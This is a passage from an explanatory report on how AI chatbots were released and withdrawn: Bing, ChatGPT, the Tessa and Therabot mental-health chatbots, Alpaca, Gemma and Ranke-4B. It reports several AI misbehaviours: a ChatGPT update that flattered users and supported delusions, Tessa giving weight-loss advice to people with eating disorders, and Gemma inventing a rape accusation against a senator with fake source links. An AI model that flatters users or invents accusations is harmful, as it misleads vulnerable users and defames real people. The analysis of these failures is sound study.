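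The limits were a blunt remedy because they left the model unchanged and kept everyone out of the long chats in which it misbehaved, including users who had enjoyed such chats without trouble. After complaints, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per chat and 60 per day and said it intended to bring back longer chats, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Still, Microsoft had found a serious fault and reduced its effects within two weeks, while Bing's chatbot was in a limited preview. This is roughly what the argument for iterative deployment predicts, and Bing's preview fits that argument better than ChatGPT's launch does.

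### The flattering update of April 2025

By 2025 OpenAI had years of experience and a much longer list of checks. Before updating the model in ChatGPT, it ran automated tests of the new version's ability and safety and had specialists chat with it. It then ran an *A/B test*, in which a small share of users got the new version and OpenAI compared their ratings and behaviour with those of users on the old one.

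An update to the GPT-4o model passed these checks, and OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April. The updated ChatGPT praised almost any idea a user had, and VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it was supporting delusions and destructive plans. ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

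OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually candid account of the mistake. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when it shouldn't. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that rewarded the model for replies users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main reward that limited flattery.

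The automatic tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some specialists said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers instead.

OpenAI took about two days after the update's release to see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took around 24 hours.

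This supports OpenAI's view that tests before a release will never catch everything. The company also learned that users were asking for deeply personal advice much more often than a year earlier. But the case also exposes a weakness in the argument, because OpenAI had tried the update on real users before the full release, and their reaction made it look better than it was. Users may complain about an insult but press the thumbs-up button for undeserved praise. The BlenderBot 3 demo had already shown how little developers can learn from users' complaints.

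The best warning came from inside the company. If OpenAI had given more weight to its specialists' views, or written a test for a fault it already knew about, it could have avoided exposing hundreds of millions of people to the update. OpenAI promised to do both in future. It also planned an optional "alpha" stage for some updates, in which volunteers would knowingly test the new version and give feedback before its release.

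### When the research label stopped fitting

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. By November 2023 it had 100 million weekly users. In February 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying consumers (quoted in 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT user base surges 350% in 18 months*). OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment at the same time.

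To tell a demo from a product, it is more useful to ask whether the developer could end the release once it had learned what it wanted to know than to count users. If BlenderBot 3 had attracted 100 million people, Meta could still have recorded their conversations, published them and closed the page. OpenAI could have closed ChatGPT in December 2022, when it was free and nobody had had time to depend on it. By April 2023, OpenAI was selling access to its newest model, GPT-4, through a ChatGPT subscription, as its *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) mentions. Closing ChatGPT would then have meant withdrawing a service that people were paying for, so the research label was out of date within about four months.

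"Research preview" was an honest description of how finished ChatGPT was, but it may not have fully explained why OpenAI released it that week. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI told staff not to present the release as a product launch, but also that its chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped to beat a competitor to market. OpenAI could have wanted both research data and a commercial lead.

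The label also seems to have affected how the company prepared. According to the reporting that Willison quotes, many employees outside the project, including some who worked on safety, did not know the launch had happened. Such a quiet launch would have been reasonable for a demo for a few thousand people.

### Why one demo survived

Accuracy probably doesn't explain why Meta withdrew Galactica while OpenAI kept ChatGPT open. Both models made things up, and Pineau later said Galactica did so less than other models because of its scientific training. She had an interest in saying so and gave VentureBeat no figures, but critics had not shown that ChatGPT was more truthful.

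Meta and OpenAI made very different claims about their demos. Meta offered access to scientific knowledge while warning that the model could be wrong, and the linguist Emily Bender mocked that combination in a post collected by The Algorithmic Bridge's *Galactica*. Mark Riedl, an AI professor, objected even to the name, which comes from a fictional encyclopedia of everything. OpenAI offered a chatbot and asked people to find its faults, so a false answer was consistent with its description, whereas it contradicted what Meta had advertised. Liam Fedus, one of ChatGPT's developers, told Heaven that OpenAI had deliberately avoided overselling it.

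The form of the output and the audience probably mattered as well. Galactica wrote articles with references, which readers could mistake for finished work, while ChatGPT replied in a conversation and often refused. Its refusals left hostile users with fewer bad answers to screenshot and showed ordinary users that it had limits. Galactica's first visitors included many scientists, who could recognise errors in their own subjects and had reason to care about them. ChatGPT quickly reached people who wanted a poem or help with an email, and an invented reference mattered less to them.

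With only two demos, nobody can say how much each difference between them contributed to their different outcomes. Researchers could test the effect of the developers' claims by giving two groups the same model, describing it to one as a source of scientific knowledge and to the other as an unfinished chatbot, and comparing how much each group trusted its answers and complained about them.

OpenAI was also more willing than Meta to tolerate criticism, but the two companies did not always differ in this way. Three months earlier, Meta had kept BlenderBot 3 open when it could answer critics by pointing to its own warnings. It could not answer scientists that way when they had taken its description of Galactica seriously.

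## Tessa and Therabot, 2022–2026: mental-health chatbots inside and outside a trial

Meta and OpenAI learned how people would react to Galactica and ChatGPT by opening them to the public. Medical researchers usually test a treatment in a *randomised controlled trial* before anyone offers it widely. They randomly assign volunteers to the treatment or to a comparison group, so any later difference between the groups is probably due to the treatment.

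Two mental-health chatbots, Tessa and Therabot, have done well in such trials. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) then offered Tessa on its website, but took it down in 2023 after it gave dieting advice. Therabot, from Dartmouth College, is still available only in research studies. The psychologist Nicholas Jacobson worked on both trials.

### The Tessa that researchers tested

Tessa delivered a version of Student Bodies, an online course that aims to prevent eating disorders. The course worked better when a human moderator encouraged the participants, but moderators cost too much for a large audience. The researchers hoped a chatbot could do part of the moderators' job. Tessa led young women through an introduction and eight text conversations on subjects such as critical comments and bingeing. It could send only replies people had written in advance.

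Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues tested Tessa on 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder, and published the results in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021). MDedge reports that 352 of the women got Tessa and 348 went on a waiting list, and that their average age was 21. The researchers followed both groups for six months and compared them using a standard effect size:

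$$d=\frac{\text{average improvement with the chatbot}-\text{average improvement on the waiting list}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Tessa reduced the women's concerns about weight and shape by 0.20 standard deviations after three months and 0.19 after six. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average woman in the Tessa group did better than about 58% of the waiting list, compared with 50% if Tessa had done nothing. Tessa had no measurable effect on depression or anxiety.

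Tessa was a cheap program with a worthwhile benefit. Most importantly, after six months the odds of still being free of a clinical eating disorder were 2.13 times as high with Tessa as on the waiting list (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). If 80% of the waiting list had stayed free of a disorder, for example, this would mean that nearly 90% of the Tessa group had.

Tessa was a scripted chatbot, but it still needed a lot of correction. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team read more than 150,000 messages over six months during development. When Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one said it was when she was underweight and could see her bones. Tessa called it "awesome" that she could recognise a moment of confidence. Another user gave "Don't eat" as a healthy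 eating goal, and Tessa suggested a pat on the back.

The team replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral wording and switched off features of the underlying chatbot platform that reacted to stray keywords, but kept the one for detecting users in crisis. Because Tessa was meant for prevention, the researchers used a screening survey to turn away people who already had an eating disorder, and told them where to find treatment. The survey detected 90% of anorexia cases but only 55% of purging disorder cases. Chan and colleagues advised developers to keep reading transcripts after a chatbot was finished, since any later change could introduce new faults.

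### Dieting advice on an eating-disorders website

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022, according to a statement reproduced in Cheddar's *How chatbots are replacing humans on eating disorder help line*. Tessa attracted much more attention in spring 2023, when NEDA decided to close its helpline and promote the chatbot. Fortune reported that the helpline's six employees and roughly 200 volunteers had dealt with nearly 70,000 people in the previous year, and that the staff had recently unionised. NEDA denied that it was closing the helpline because of the union, citing its growing legal liability and saying that some people were waiting a week or more for information.

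Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) describes how Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa that May. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and its answer included healthy eating habits. When she asked for details, Tessa said that she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. A focus on weight loss can make an eating disorder worse, even though many people would see this as ordinary diet advice. Gizmodo reported that the psychologist Alexis Conason got similar advice from Tessa.

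NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots. It first said that someone had hacked the chatbot, and TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* reported that NEDA blamed "bad actors". Microsoft had far better reason to blame hostile users for Tay's behaviour, since Maxwell had opened with about the most predictable question a visitor to NEDA's website could ask.

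### What had changed since the trial

Cass (formerly X2AI), the company that ran Tessa, soon offered another explanation. Its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told NPR, in the article Michigan Public carried, that a 2022 systems upgrade had included an "enhanced question and answer feature" based on generative AI. Tessa could now write new sentences. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped lead the team that built Tessa, said the version they studied "couldn't go off the rails" because people had written all its responses.

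Rauws said NEDA's contract covered the upgrade. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said the company had never told NEDA about it. According to the Daily Beast's *Eating Disorder Group Unaware of Chatbot’s AI Upgrade Before It Went Rogue*, she believed Tessa was still running in its original form. Only the contract and the correspondence could settle who was right, but under both accounts the deployed Tessa had a generative feature that the researchers had not tested. Chan and colleagues had deliberately removed functions to keep Tessa on its script, and the upgrade reversed that choice.

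The generative feature may not account for every bad reply. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorders charity, complained that Tessa had told her to choose fruit over "unhealthy" snacks such as crisps. Rauws said this text was scripted, while Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that even the original Tessa was not truly rule-based, because an algorithm helped to choose its replies, sometimes badly. Fitzsimmons-Craft's assurance was therefore too strong, as her team's transcripts show. But reviewers can find and delete a bad scripted reply in advance, which is impossible with a generated reply because it doesn't exist until a user sends a message.

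The same advice can also suit one group of patients and harm another. *Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety* mentions that a health system had adapted Tess, the company's general chatbot, to support weight management in adolescents with early signs of diabetes. Nobody has shown that Tessa's diet advice came from that work.

Tessa's users had also changed. The researchers had tried to keep people with eating disorders out of the program, but some users of the public version said Tessa gave them diet advice even after they told it they had an eating disorder.

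Rauws said Maxwell's complaint about the generative feature was not the first. According to him, NEDA had reported an answer outside its guidelines earlier in 2023 and Cass had dealt with it at once, but Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant. If someone had regularly read the conversations, they might have caught the diet advice before Maxwell did. Chan and colleagues had spent at most 60 hours over six months reading the transcripts of 2,409 people, almost as many as the roughly 2,500 users Gizmodo reported. Outsiders still do not know how many of NEDA's users received harmful advice.

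### Therabot's trial

Jacobson and the psychiatrist Michael Heinz began developing Therabot at Dartmouth in 2019. Unlike the original Tessa, it generates its own replies. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) reports that the first version expressed suicidal thoughts of its own, and that the second always blamed users' problems on their parents. Because the researchers had not released these versions, they could discard them without exposing distressed members of the public to them.

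The researchers then fine-tuned a language model on conversations experts had written to imitate cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report testing it on 210 American adults recruited through advertisements. The participants had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The trial excluded people under treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis, according to its registry entry, Veeva's *Chatbot for depression, anxiety, and eating disorders*.

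The researchers gave 106 people Therabot and put 104 on a waiting list for eight weeks. The app prompted its users every day for the first four weeks, after which they could keep using it without prompts. On average, they sent 260 messages and spent about six hours with it.

The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* gives the main results. The depression questionnaire is scored from 0 to 27, and a five-point drop is clinically meaningful.

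| Outcome | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop in depression score, Therabot | 6.13 | 7.93 |
| Average drop in depression score, waiting list | 2.63 | 4.22 |
| Effect size for anxiety | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Effect size for weight concerns | 0.82 | 0.63 |

These are large effects for four weeks of use. Again assuming a bell curve, the average participant with anxiety who used Therabot improved more than about 80% of people on the waiting list did. But Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) led with a 51% average fall in depressive symptoms, without subtracting the improvement in the waiting-list group. By the eighth week, depressive symptoms in that group had fallen more than half as much.

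A waiting list is also a lenient comparison, because people on it know they are not being treated. Some of Therabot's benefit may have come from the daily prompts or the feeling of receiving help. Heinz and colleagues called for trials comparing Therabot with another active treatment.

### How much depended on the staff

Trained staff checked all of Therabot's replies after it sent them. When a reply was inappropriate, they contacted the participant to correct it. They did this 13 times, for example when Therabot had given medical advice, and stepped in another 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts. If Therabot detected a crisis, it also automatically showed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line.

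Staff corrected Therabot's replies 13 times in roughly 26,000 user messages, a low rate of about one in every 2,000. But they intervened 28 times in all for only 106 people. At the same rate per person, if 100,000 people used Therabot for the same period, staff would have to intervene about 14,000 times for safety and 12,000 times to correct a reply. The public would also include people the trial excluded.

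Symptoms might still improve on average without the staff, since at most 28 participants ever needed their help. The safety record is much less likely to be as good, because participants who mentioned suicide had a trained person to follow up, and the trial cannot show what would have happened to them alone with the app. The researchers could count from the existing records how many of the 15 safety cases the automatic crisis detector caught. If it missed several, a version without staff would leave people in such cases with no help.

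Heinz made a similar distinction, saying that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health" and that the team had to be able to intervene immediately. In The Dartmouth's *Q&A with Geisel professor and AI therapy researcher Nicholas Jacobson* (2025), Jacobson warned against assuming that the results applied to other AI products.

The warning has held up. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) covers a chatbot that did not help people around the time of pregnancy and birth. A good result for one chatbot doesn't show that chatbots work in general, and Tessa's history suggests that the result may not even apply to the same chatbot a year later.

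Tessa's trial tested scripted replies on women the researchers had screened. NEDA's visitors got generated replies without effective screening, a combination nobody had tested. *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on eating-disorder technology, is therefore misleading when it treats Tessa as a chatbot that failed despite passing a trial.

Cass could have tested Tessa's generative features in a trial. In October 2023, the makers of Woebot, another chatbot, randomly assigned 160 people to use either its scripted version or one with generative features for two weeks (*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*). Neither version was available for general use. A trial that small would probably miss rare harms, but it could have caught a fault that two outsiders found just by asking Tessa questions.

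Releasing a chatbot outside a trial can also go well. JEM's makers kept their chatbot scripted, and *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* reports high user satisfaction in its first six months of everyday use. Satisfied users may have been more likely to answer the survey.

### Therabot since the trial

Therabot is still not on sale. In April 2025 Jacobson hoped to compare it directly with human therapists and use the evidence to get clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reported that several trials in different clinical settings were finishing or about to start, and that Jacobson and Heinz had founded a company, Therabot Labs, to eventually bring it to patients. One planned study, listed by Clinical Trials Finder as *Use of a Generative AI (Gen-AI)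 Chatbot for Anxiety and Depression*, would test a version on 15 people with cannabis use disorder.

In August 2026 Heinz told Valley News (2026) that he couldn't say when, or whether, Therabot would reach the market. He doubted that the FDA would ever approve it, because the agency is used to judging products that stay the same and Therabot is meant to keep changing. That is a difficulty for developers, but Tessa illustrates why a regulator might want to judge a fixed version. If a developer can replace the tested system after approval, the regulator may know little about what patients are using.

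Two products unrelated to the Dartmouth trial are also called Therabot. One analyses chat logs for relationship problems, and the other is a subscription wellness app. Someone who reads about the trial and searches for the name could easily download one of them by mistake.

### People who have no therapist

Caution also has a downside, because most people who might benefit from Therabot cannot simply see a therapist instead. Jacobson said that about one in five people has an anxiety or depressive disorder in a given year, and that most of them do not have a session with a mental-health professional. The United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone for every available provider. Almost 75% of trial participants who received Therabot were not getting medication or other therapy at the time.

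Removing Tessa had a similar downside. NEDA was right to take down a chatbot that gave diet advice, but the scripted program had helped women in a trial, and fewer than 20% of people who develop an eating disorder receive treatment. NEDA was also closing its helpline, and Ostroff, who had complained about Tessa, asked what the organization was going to do with all those people.

This argument is stronger against withholding a tool until it is perfect than against requiring supervision, because the evidence that Therabot helps people comes from a supervised trial. Dominic Candido, a psychologist not involved in the project, also worries that people could become dependent on a chatbot that is always available. Heinz acknowledged that some participants had formed a bond with Therabot and seemed disappointed when the trial ended.

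Even with Therabot withheld, many people use general chatbots, which weren't designed as therapists. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a February 2026 study in which 16 physicians judged 888 chatbot answers to questions written to resemble those of real patients. They rated 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, and 13.5% of those from GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model. These were general medical questions, so the figures don't show how the chatbots would handle a suicidal user. For mental health, an August 2026 review identified 22 types of harm across 119 papers but found it unclear how often problems such as sycophancy occur.

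The Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025) describes how Ryan McBain asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini questions about suicide that carried different levels of risk. Testing separate questions can expose dangerous answers, but it cannot reproduce months of conversation.

Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025, left nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT "therapist" she called Harry, according to Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Her human therapist did not know she was suicidal. The transcript does not show that the chatbot caused her death, but during those months no one who could have helped was reading what she wrote.

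In the Therabot trial, somebody would have been supervising the conversations. Supervision might discourage people from confiding, since Jacobson suspected participants felt comfortable with a bot because it wouldn't judge them. Some participants still disclosed suicidal thoughts during the trial.

The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, but if people without a therapist would otherwise use ChatGPT, the useful comparison is with ChatGPT. Researchers could recruit people who already confide in a general chatbot, let half of them switch to Therabot, and have staff monitor both groups. If Therabot users improved more and needed fewer interventions, it would be much harder to defend keeping Therabot from the public.

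Clinics could also offer Therabot with supervision before any public release. Chan and colleagues' reviewers read at least 2,000 lines of transcript an hour. At that speed, 260 messages and as many replies take about 16 minutes to read, so one full-time reviewer could cover about 1,200 people over eight weeks. Therabot's replies are probably longer than Tessa's, and a clinic would need reviewers at night, when distressed people often write. But even if the work took five times as long, one reviewer could cover about 250 people, far more than a therapist could see every week.

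Vermont has chosen stricter supervision than Therabot had. Under a law signed in June 2026, patients may receive AI-written mental-health advice only after a licensed professional has checked it, Valley News reported. Therabot's staff read its replies only after they were sent, so it could answer someone at three in the morning without waiting for a reviewer.

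## Alpaca, Gemma and Ranke-4B, 2023–2026: publishing a model without a public chat page

Therabot's developers published their results but did not release the chatbot. Other developers have published training data or a model's weights but closed the chat page or never opened one. Stanford University closed the demo of its chatbot Alpaca in March 2023 but left the code and data online. Google removed its Gemma models from one of its websites in autumn 2025, but developers still had the weights. A team at the University of Zurich plans to let researchers, but not the public, use its historical model Ranke-4B. Each of the three developers intended its model for a particular audience, but other people were interested too.

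### A chatbot for under $600

Academics in early 2023 had no easily accessible model to study that was nearly as capable as OpenAI's. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) described a cheap substitute. They started with the smallest version of Meta's Llama, which has 7 billion weights. They took 175 instructions with answers written by people, showed samples to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model, and had it generate 52,000 more. Generating them cost less than $500. Fine-tuning Llama on the examples took three hours and cost less than $100.

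Five students on the project compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With so few comparisons, its true win rate could have been anywhere from about 43% to 58%. Many of the tasks, such as writing emails and social media posts, required little factual knowledge. Alpaca seemed to make things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma replaced in 1974.

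Taori and colleagues limited Alpaca to academic research for three reasons. Llama's licence prohibited commercial use, OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to develop competitors, and the team had not designed adequate safety measures. The first two reasons would have applied even to a perfectly safe chatbot, and only the third concerned the people who might talk to it.

Stanford put Alpaca on a public chat page even though its makers described the model as not ready for general use. The team hoped that visitors would find and report failures it had missed, which was a reasonable use of a demo. The terms allowed only non-commercial use, but that wouldn't protect a visitor who asked about their medication from a wrong answer.

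### What Stanford published

The Alpaca team published its 52,000 training examples, the code that generated them and the fine-tuning code. It argued that the main risk came from describing the method, because this showed anyone, including malicious people, how cheaply they could make such a model. Once the method was public, it said, releasing the data and code would add little danger and would greatly help other researchers.

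The argument is sound for people with the money and skill to follow the method anyway. But it makes each release look harmless once the previous one has happened, so the important decision was whether to publish the method at all. Taori and colleagues considered that question, thought publishing might also prompt academics to work on defences, and concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks.

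The Alpaca team assessed the demo separately, because a chat page could spread harmful content more widely and make spam, fraud and disinformation easier. They filtered its output with OpenAI's moderation service and added a *watermark*, a statistical pattern in word choice that lets others detect, with some probability, that a text came from Alpaca. The team acknowledged that anyone who ran the model on their own computer could avoid both measures.

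### Why the demo closed

The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) says the demo ended on 21 March, eight days after Alpaca was announced. Many people heard that Stanford had closed it because Alpaca made things up. AI Business' *That Was Fast* had "for Hallucinating" in its headline, and TechSpot's *Stanford pulls Alpaca chatbot citing "hallucinations," costs, and safety concerns* listed hallucinations first among three reasons.

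In its own statement, Stanford said that the demo had mostly achieved its goal of making the research accessible, and that the team was closing it because of "the hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters". Stanford did not mention false output.

The reference to filters probably did not mean false output. OpenAI's moderation service looked for content that broke OpenAI's usage policies, and naming the wrong capital of Tanzania does not break them. The team had also published that mistake on the day the demo opened, so it can hardly have surprised them. False output may have added to the pressure on Stanford, but the only evidence that it was the main cause is a few headlines.

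It is harder to tell whether cost or safety mattered more, because Stanford published neither its hosting bill nor a count of bad replies. Every message to a chat page uses paid computer time, so running a popular demo can easily cost more than the $600 spent making the model. A university can leave code and data online for almost nothing. Cost alone might have closed Alpaca's chat page within a few months, even if the model had been completely safe.

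### The leak of Llama

Stanford had also intended to publish Alpaca's weights and asked Meta for guidance, because they were a modified version of Llama's. The solution, which Tatsu Lab's *Stanford Alpaca* documents, was a "weight diff", a file containing the difference between the two models:

$$D = W_{\text{Alpaca}} - W_{\text{Llama}}$$

Anyone who has Llama's weights can add $D$ to them and get Alpaca, but the file is of little use to anyone else. Stanford could therefore share its work without distributing Meta's, and in principle only people with access to Llama could run Alpaca.

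But Llama's weights had leaked a week after Meta released them to approved researchers, before Alpaca existed. Willison noted in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that by mid-March people had shown the smallest Llama running on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, although "glacially slowly".

Gated access to weights works only if every approved person keeps the files private for as long as they have them, so the chance of at least one leak grows with the number of recipients, just as the chance of at least one bad reply grows with the number of messages. If a developer approved 1,000 people and each independently had a 0.1% chance of passing the weights on, the chance of a leak would be about 63%. Careful vetting can lower each person's chance of leaking the weights, but a developer who wants the model to be useful to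 science will also want many recipients.

Meta's restrictions still had some effect after the leak. Stanford followed the licence, and a company would have taken a legal risk by building a product on leaked weights. Most members of the public could not have installed the weights. The restrictions failed to stop people who had technical skill and cared little about the licence, including many of the people Meta would have wanted to keep out.

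### A senator asks about herself

Gemma is a family of fairly small models whose weights Google publishes for developers to build on. People could also try Gemma in AI Studio, a Google website for developers.

At a Senate hearing on 29 October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, complained that Gemma had invented a child-abuse accusation against the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. In a letter to Google's chief executive the next day, Blackburn (2025) described a second false accusation, this one against herself. When someone asked whether she had been accused of rape, Gemma replied that during a 1987 campaign a state trooper had made allegations against her, including of non-consensual acts, and supplied links to news articles as evidence.

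None of this was true. There was no such accusation or trooper, and her state senate campaign was in 1998. The links led to error pages or unrelated articles. Galactica's output had also included made-up references to support false claims, but a made-up reference in a paper on algorithms does not accuse anyone of a crime.

Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, which The Independent called a popular developer platform, but developers could still use the model. According to *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), Google replied to Blackburn by distinguishing "consumer products" from "developer models" such as Gemma. Google also said that the false statements were hallucinations, which affect all large language models, and that it considered the removal sufficient.

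The distinction was real, but Google had not enforced it. Blackburn called Gemma "a publicly accessible tool", and AI Studio could be both that and a website for developers. A developer may understand that a chat box with Google's name on it is for testing a component, but other visitors have seen dozens of similar boxes, most of them meant to answer questions.

A label about intended users also doesn't help the person a false answer is about, just as BlenderBot 3's warnings didn't help Marietje Schaake. If Gemma accuses someone of a made-up crime, the accusation is just as false when a professional programmer reads it.

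### What the removal achieved

Blackburn correctly argued that the removal did not stop developers who had already built Gemma into hundreds of applications. Google could not edit the copies other people held, so it could not comply with her demand to shut the model down until it was under control. It could only have stopped distributing new copies.

The removal probably reduced how many people came across such an answer by accident. Someone checking a rumour about a senator will type the question into a convenient chat page, and is unlikely to download several gigabytes of weights first. Closing Google's page would not stop someone who wanted to produce false stories about her, because they could easily make them up without Gemma. Meta's withdrawal of Galactica's demo had much the same effect.

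How much Gemma's removal from AI Studio helped depends on how people were using it there. Google could count the accounts that had asked Gemma about named people and had never used it to build anything. If there were many, the removal closed an important way for the public to reach the model. If nearly all such questions came through other companies' applications, the removal mainly stopped the answers from appearing under Google's name.

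Blackburn overstated Gemma's reach when she wrote that 200 million people had downloaded it. Google counts downloads, and one developer can download a model many times.

Her strongest evidence was that Google's main chatbot, Gemini, did not invent accusations when asked the same question. She concluded that Google's choices had caused the fault, which was not inherent to the technology. One question is a weak test, but Google could plausibly have done better. In its work on LaMDA, the company had found that a larger model with access to a search engine made fewer unsupported claims. However, developers choose Gemma partly because it is small enough to run on their own computers, and those who download the weights do not also get a search tool or filter that runs on Google's servers.

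Downloaded copies of a model do keep its training. Google could train Gemma to decline questions about whether a named person has committed a crime unless the user supplies a document to answer from. Developers could train this behaviour away, but most would have no reason to, and applications built on the new version would be safer. That would have addressed Blackburn's complaint better than closing a web page.

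Blackburn also accused Google of bias against conservatives. Evidence about two conservatives is not enough to establish this. A researcher with the weights could ask Gemma the same question about all 100 senators, many times each, and compare the answers by party. One advantage of having the weights available is that nobody needs Google's permission to run this test.

Starbuck had already sued Google for defamation on 22 October over 22 statements that he attributes to its AI tools. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), but did not find Google liable. At this stage the court had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true and decide only whether he could possibly win. Those allegations included his claim that the false statements had reached 2,843,917 users, a number that came from Google's AI itself.

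Google argued that no reasonable person would rely on its model's answers, because it warns users that they may be inaccurate. The court postponed this question because it had no evidence of which warnings users had seen. An earlier case in Georgia, which OpenAI won, had examined such warnings only after both sides had gathered evidence. Starbuck also says he wrote to Google's legal department twice before the first of the 22 statements. If he can prove that the right people there knew about the problem and did nothing, a warning that the model makes mistakes may not help Google much.

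Gemma was back in AI Studio by 2 April 2026, when a new version launched (The Next Web, 2026). In its announcement, *Gemma 4*, Google invited readers to "start experimenting in seconds" there and reported that developers had downloaded Gemma models over 400 million times. The invitation will attract developers, but it is unlikely to discourage other people from using the model.

### Why Ranke-4B is meant to be offensive

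Google would presumably have liked to remove Gemma's false accusations, but the Zurich team can't remove Ranke-4B's offensive replies without losing part of what it wants to study.

Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain in *History LLMs* that ordinary language models are poor guides to how people in the past saw their future. A historian studying the Munich Agreement of 1938 cannot forget the war that followed. A model trained on modern text has the same problem, and telling it to pretend that it is 1938 does not remove what it has learned. The team therefore trains models from scratch on text published before a fixed date. The project is named after the historian Leopold von Ranke, who wanted to show the past as it actually was.

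The Ranke-4B models have 4 billion weights, and their cutoff dates run from 1913 to 1946. When someone asks the 1913 version about the gravest dangers to peace, it generates an answer about tensions in the Balkans and the ambitions of Austria and Germany. It has no information about the First World War.

A model trained on books and newspapers from before 1913 also learns their racism and misogyny. SourcePulse's *history-llms*, a summary of the project, describes this as a feature for studying how people expressed such views. A refusal would be useless to a historian who asks how educated Europeans justified empire, because the historian needs to see their reasons.

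This rules out the usual remedies. Human feedback could teach Ranke-4B to reject racist premises, but its answers would then reflect the values of the people who trained it. The team instead tries to turn the model into a chatbot while disturbing its period judgements as little as possible. A safety classifier would leave the model intact but block many of the replies researchers want to study. A developer who can't make a model inoffensive without spoiling it can mainly control who uses it.

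The team proposed a "responsible access framework" that would let researchers use the models for scholarly purposes while preventing misuse, and asked for suggestions. About five months after the project appeared online, SourcePulse still listed the models as unreleased.

Such a framework has to specify what an approved researcher receives. Weights would allow the closest study but could leak, as Llama's did. A password-protected chat page would be safer but would make it harder to check whether modern material had got into the training data, which is a risk because old texts often carry wrong dates. In the forum discussion *History LLMs*, which iamwil opened in 2025, one of the developers called this "one of our fears". The team drops documents from sources with doubtful dates and tests whether the model knows facts from after its cutoff. Outside researchers could look for modern material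 that these tests miss, but only if the team gives them access.

The Ranke-4B project attracted many people to whom it did not plan to give access. Its description invited readers to imagine interviewing thousands of educated people from 1913. One reader in the *History LLMs* thread was delighted by this until they saw that access was for researchers, and concluded that "they didn’t mean me". Another commenter defended the restriction as ordinary prudence, saying that historians know more than most people about past mistakes. The discussion received more than 400 comments, so the team had apparently made a research tool sound fun to use.

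### Old opinions in a book and in a chat

On 27 April 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford publicly released a similar model, talkie, which has 13 billion weights and learned from English text published before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) links to a public chat page and to the weights, which anyone may download, change and use commercially. The developers trained it to converse using questions and answers drawn from old reference works. One practical advantage of the cutoff is that works published before 1931 are out of copyright in the United States.

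Talkie weakens the case for restricting Ranke-4B, because someone who wants a chatbot with early 20th-century prejudices can now get one without the Zurich team's permission. The team can still decline to provide another, but its restrictions now prevent less misuse than they would have in 2025.

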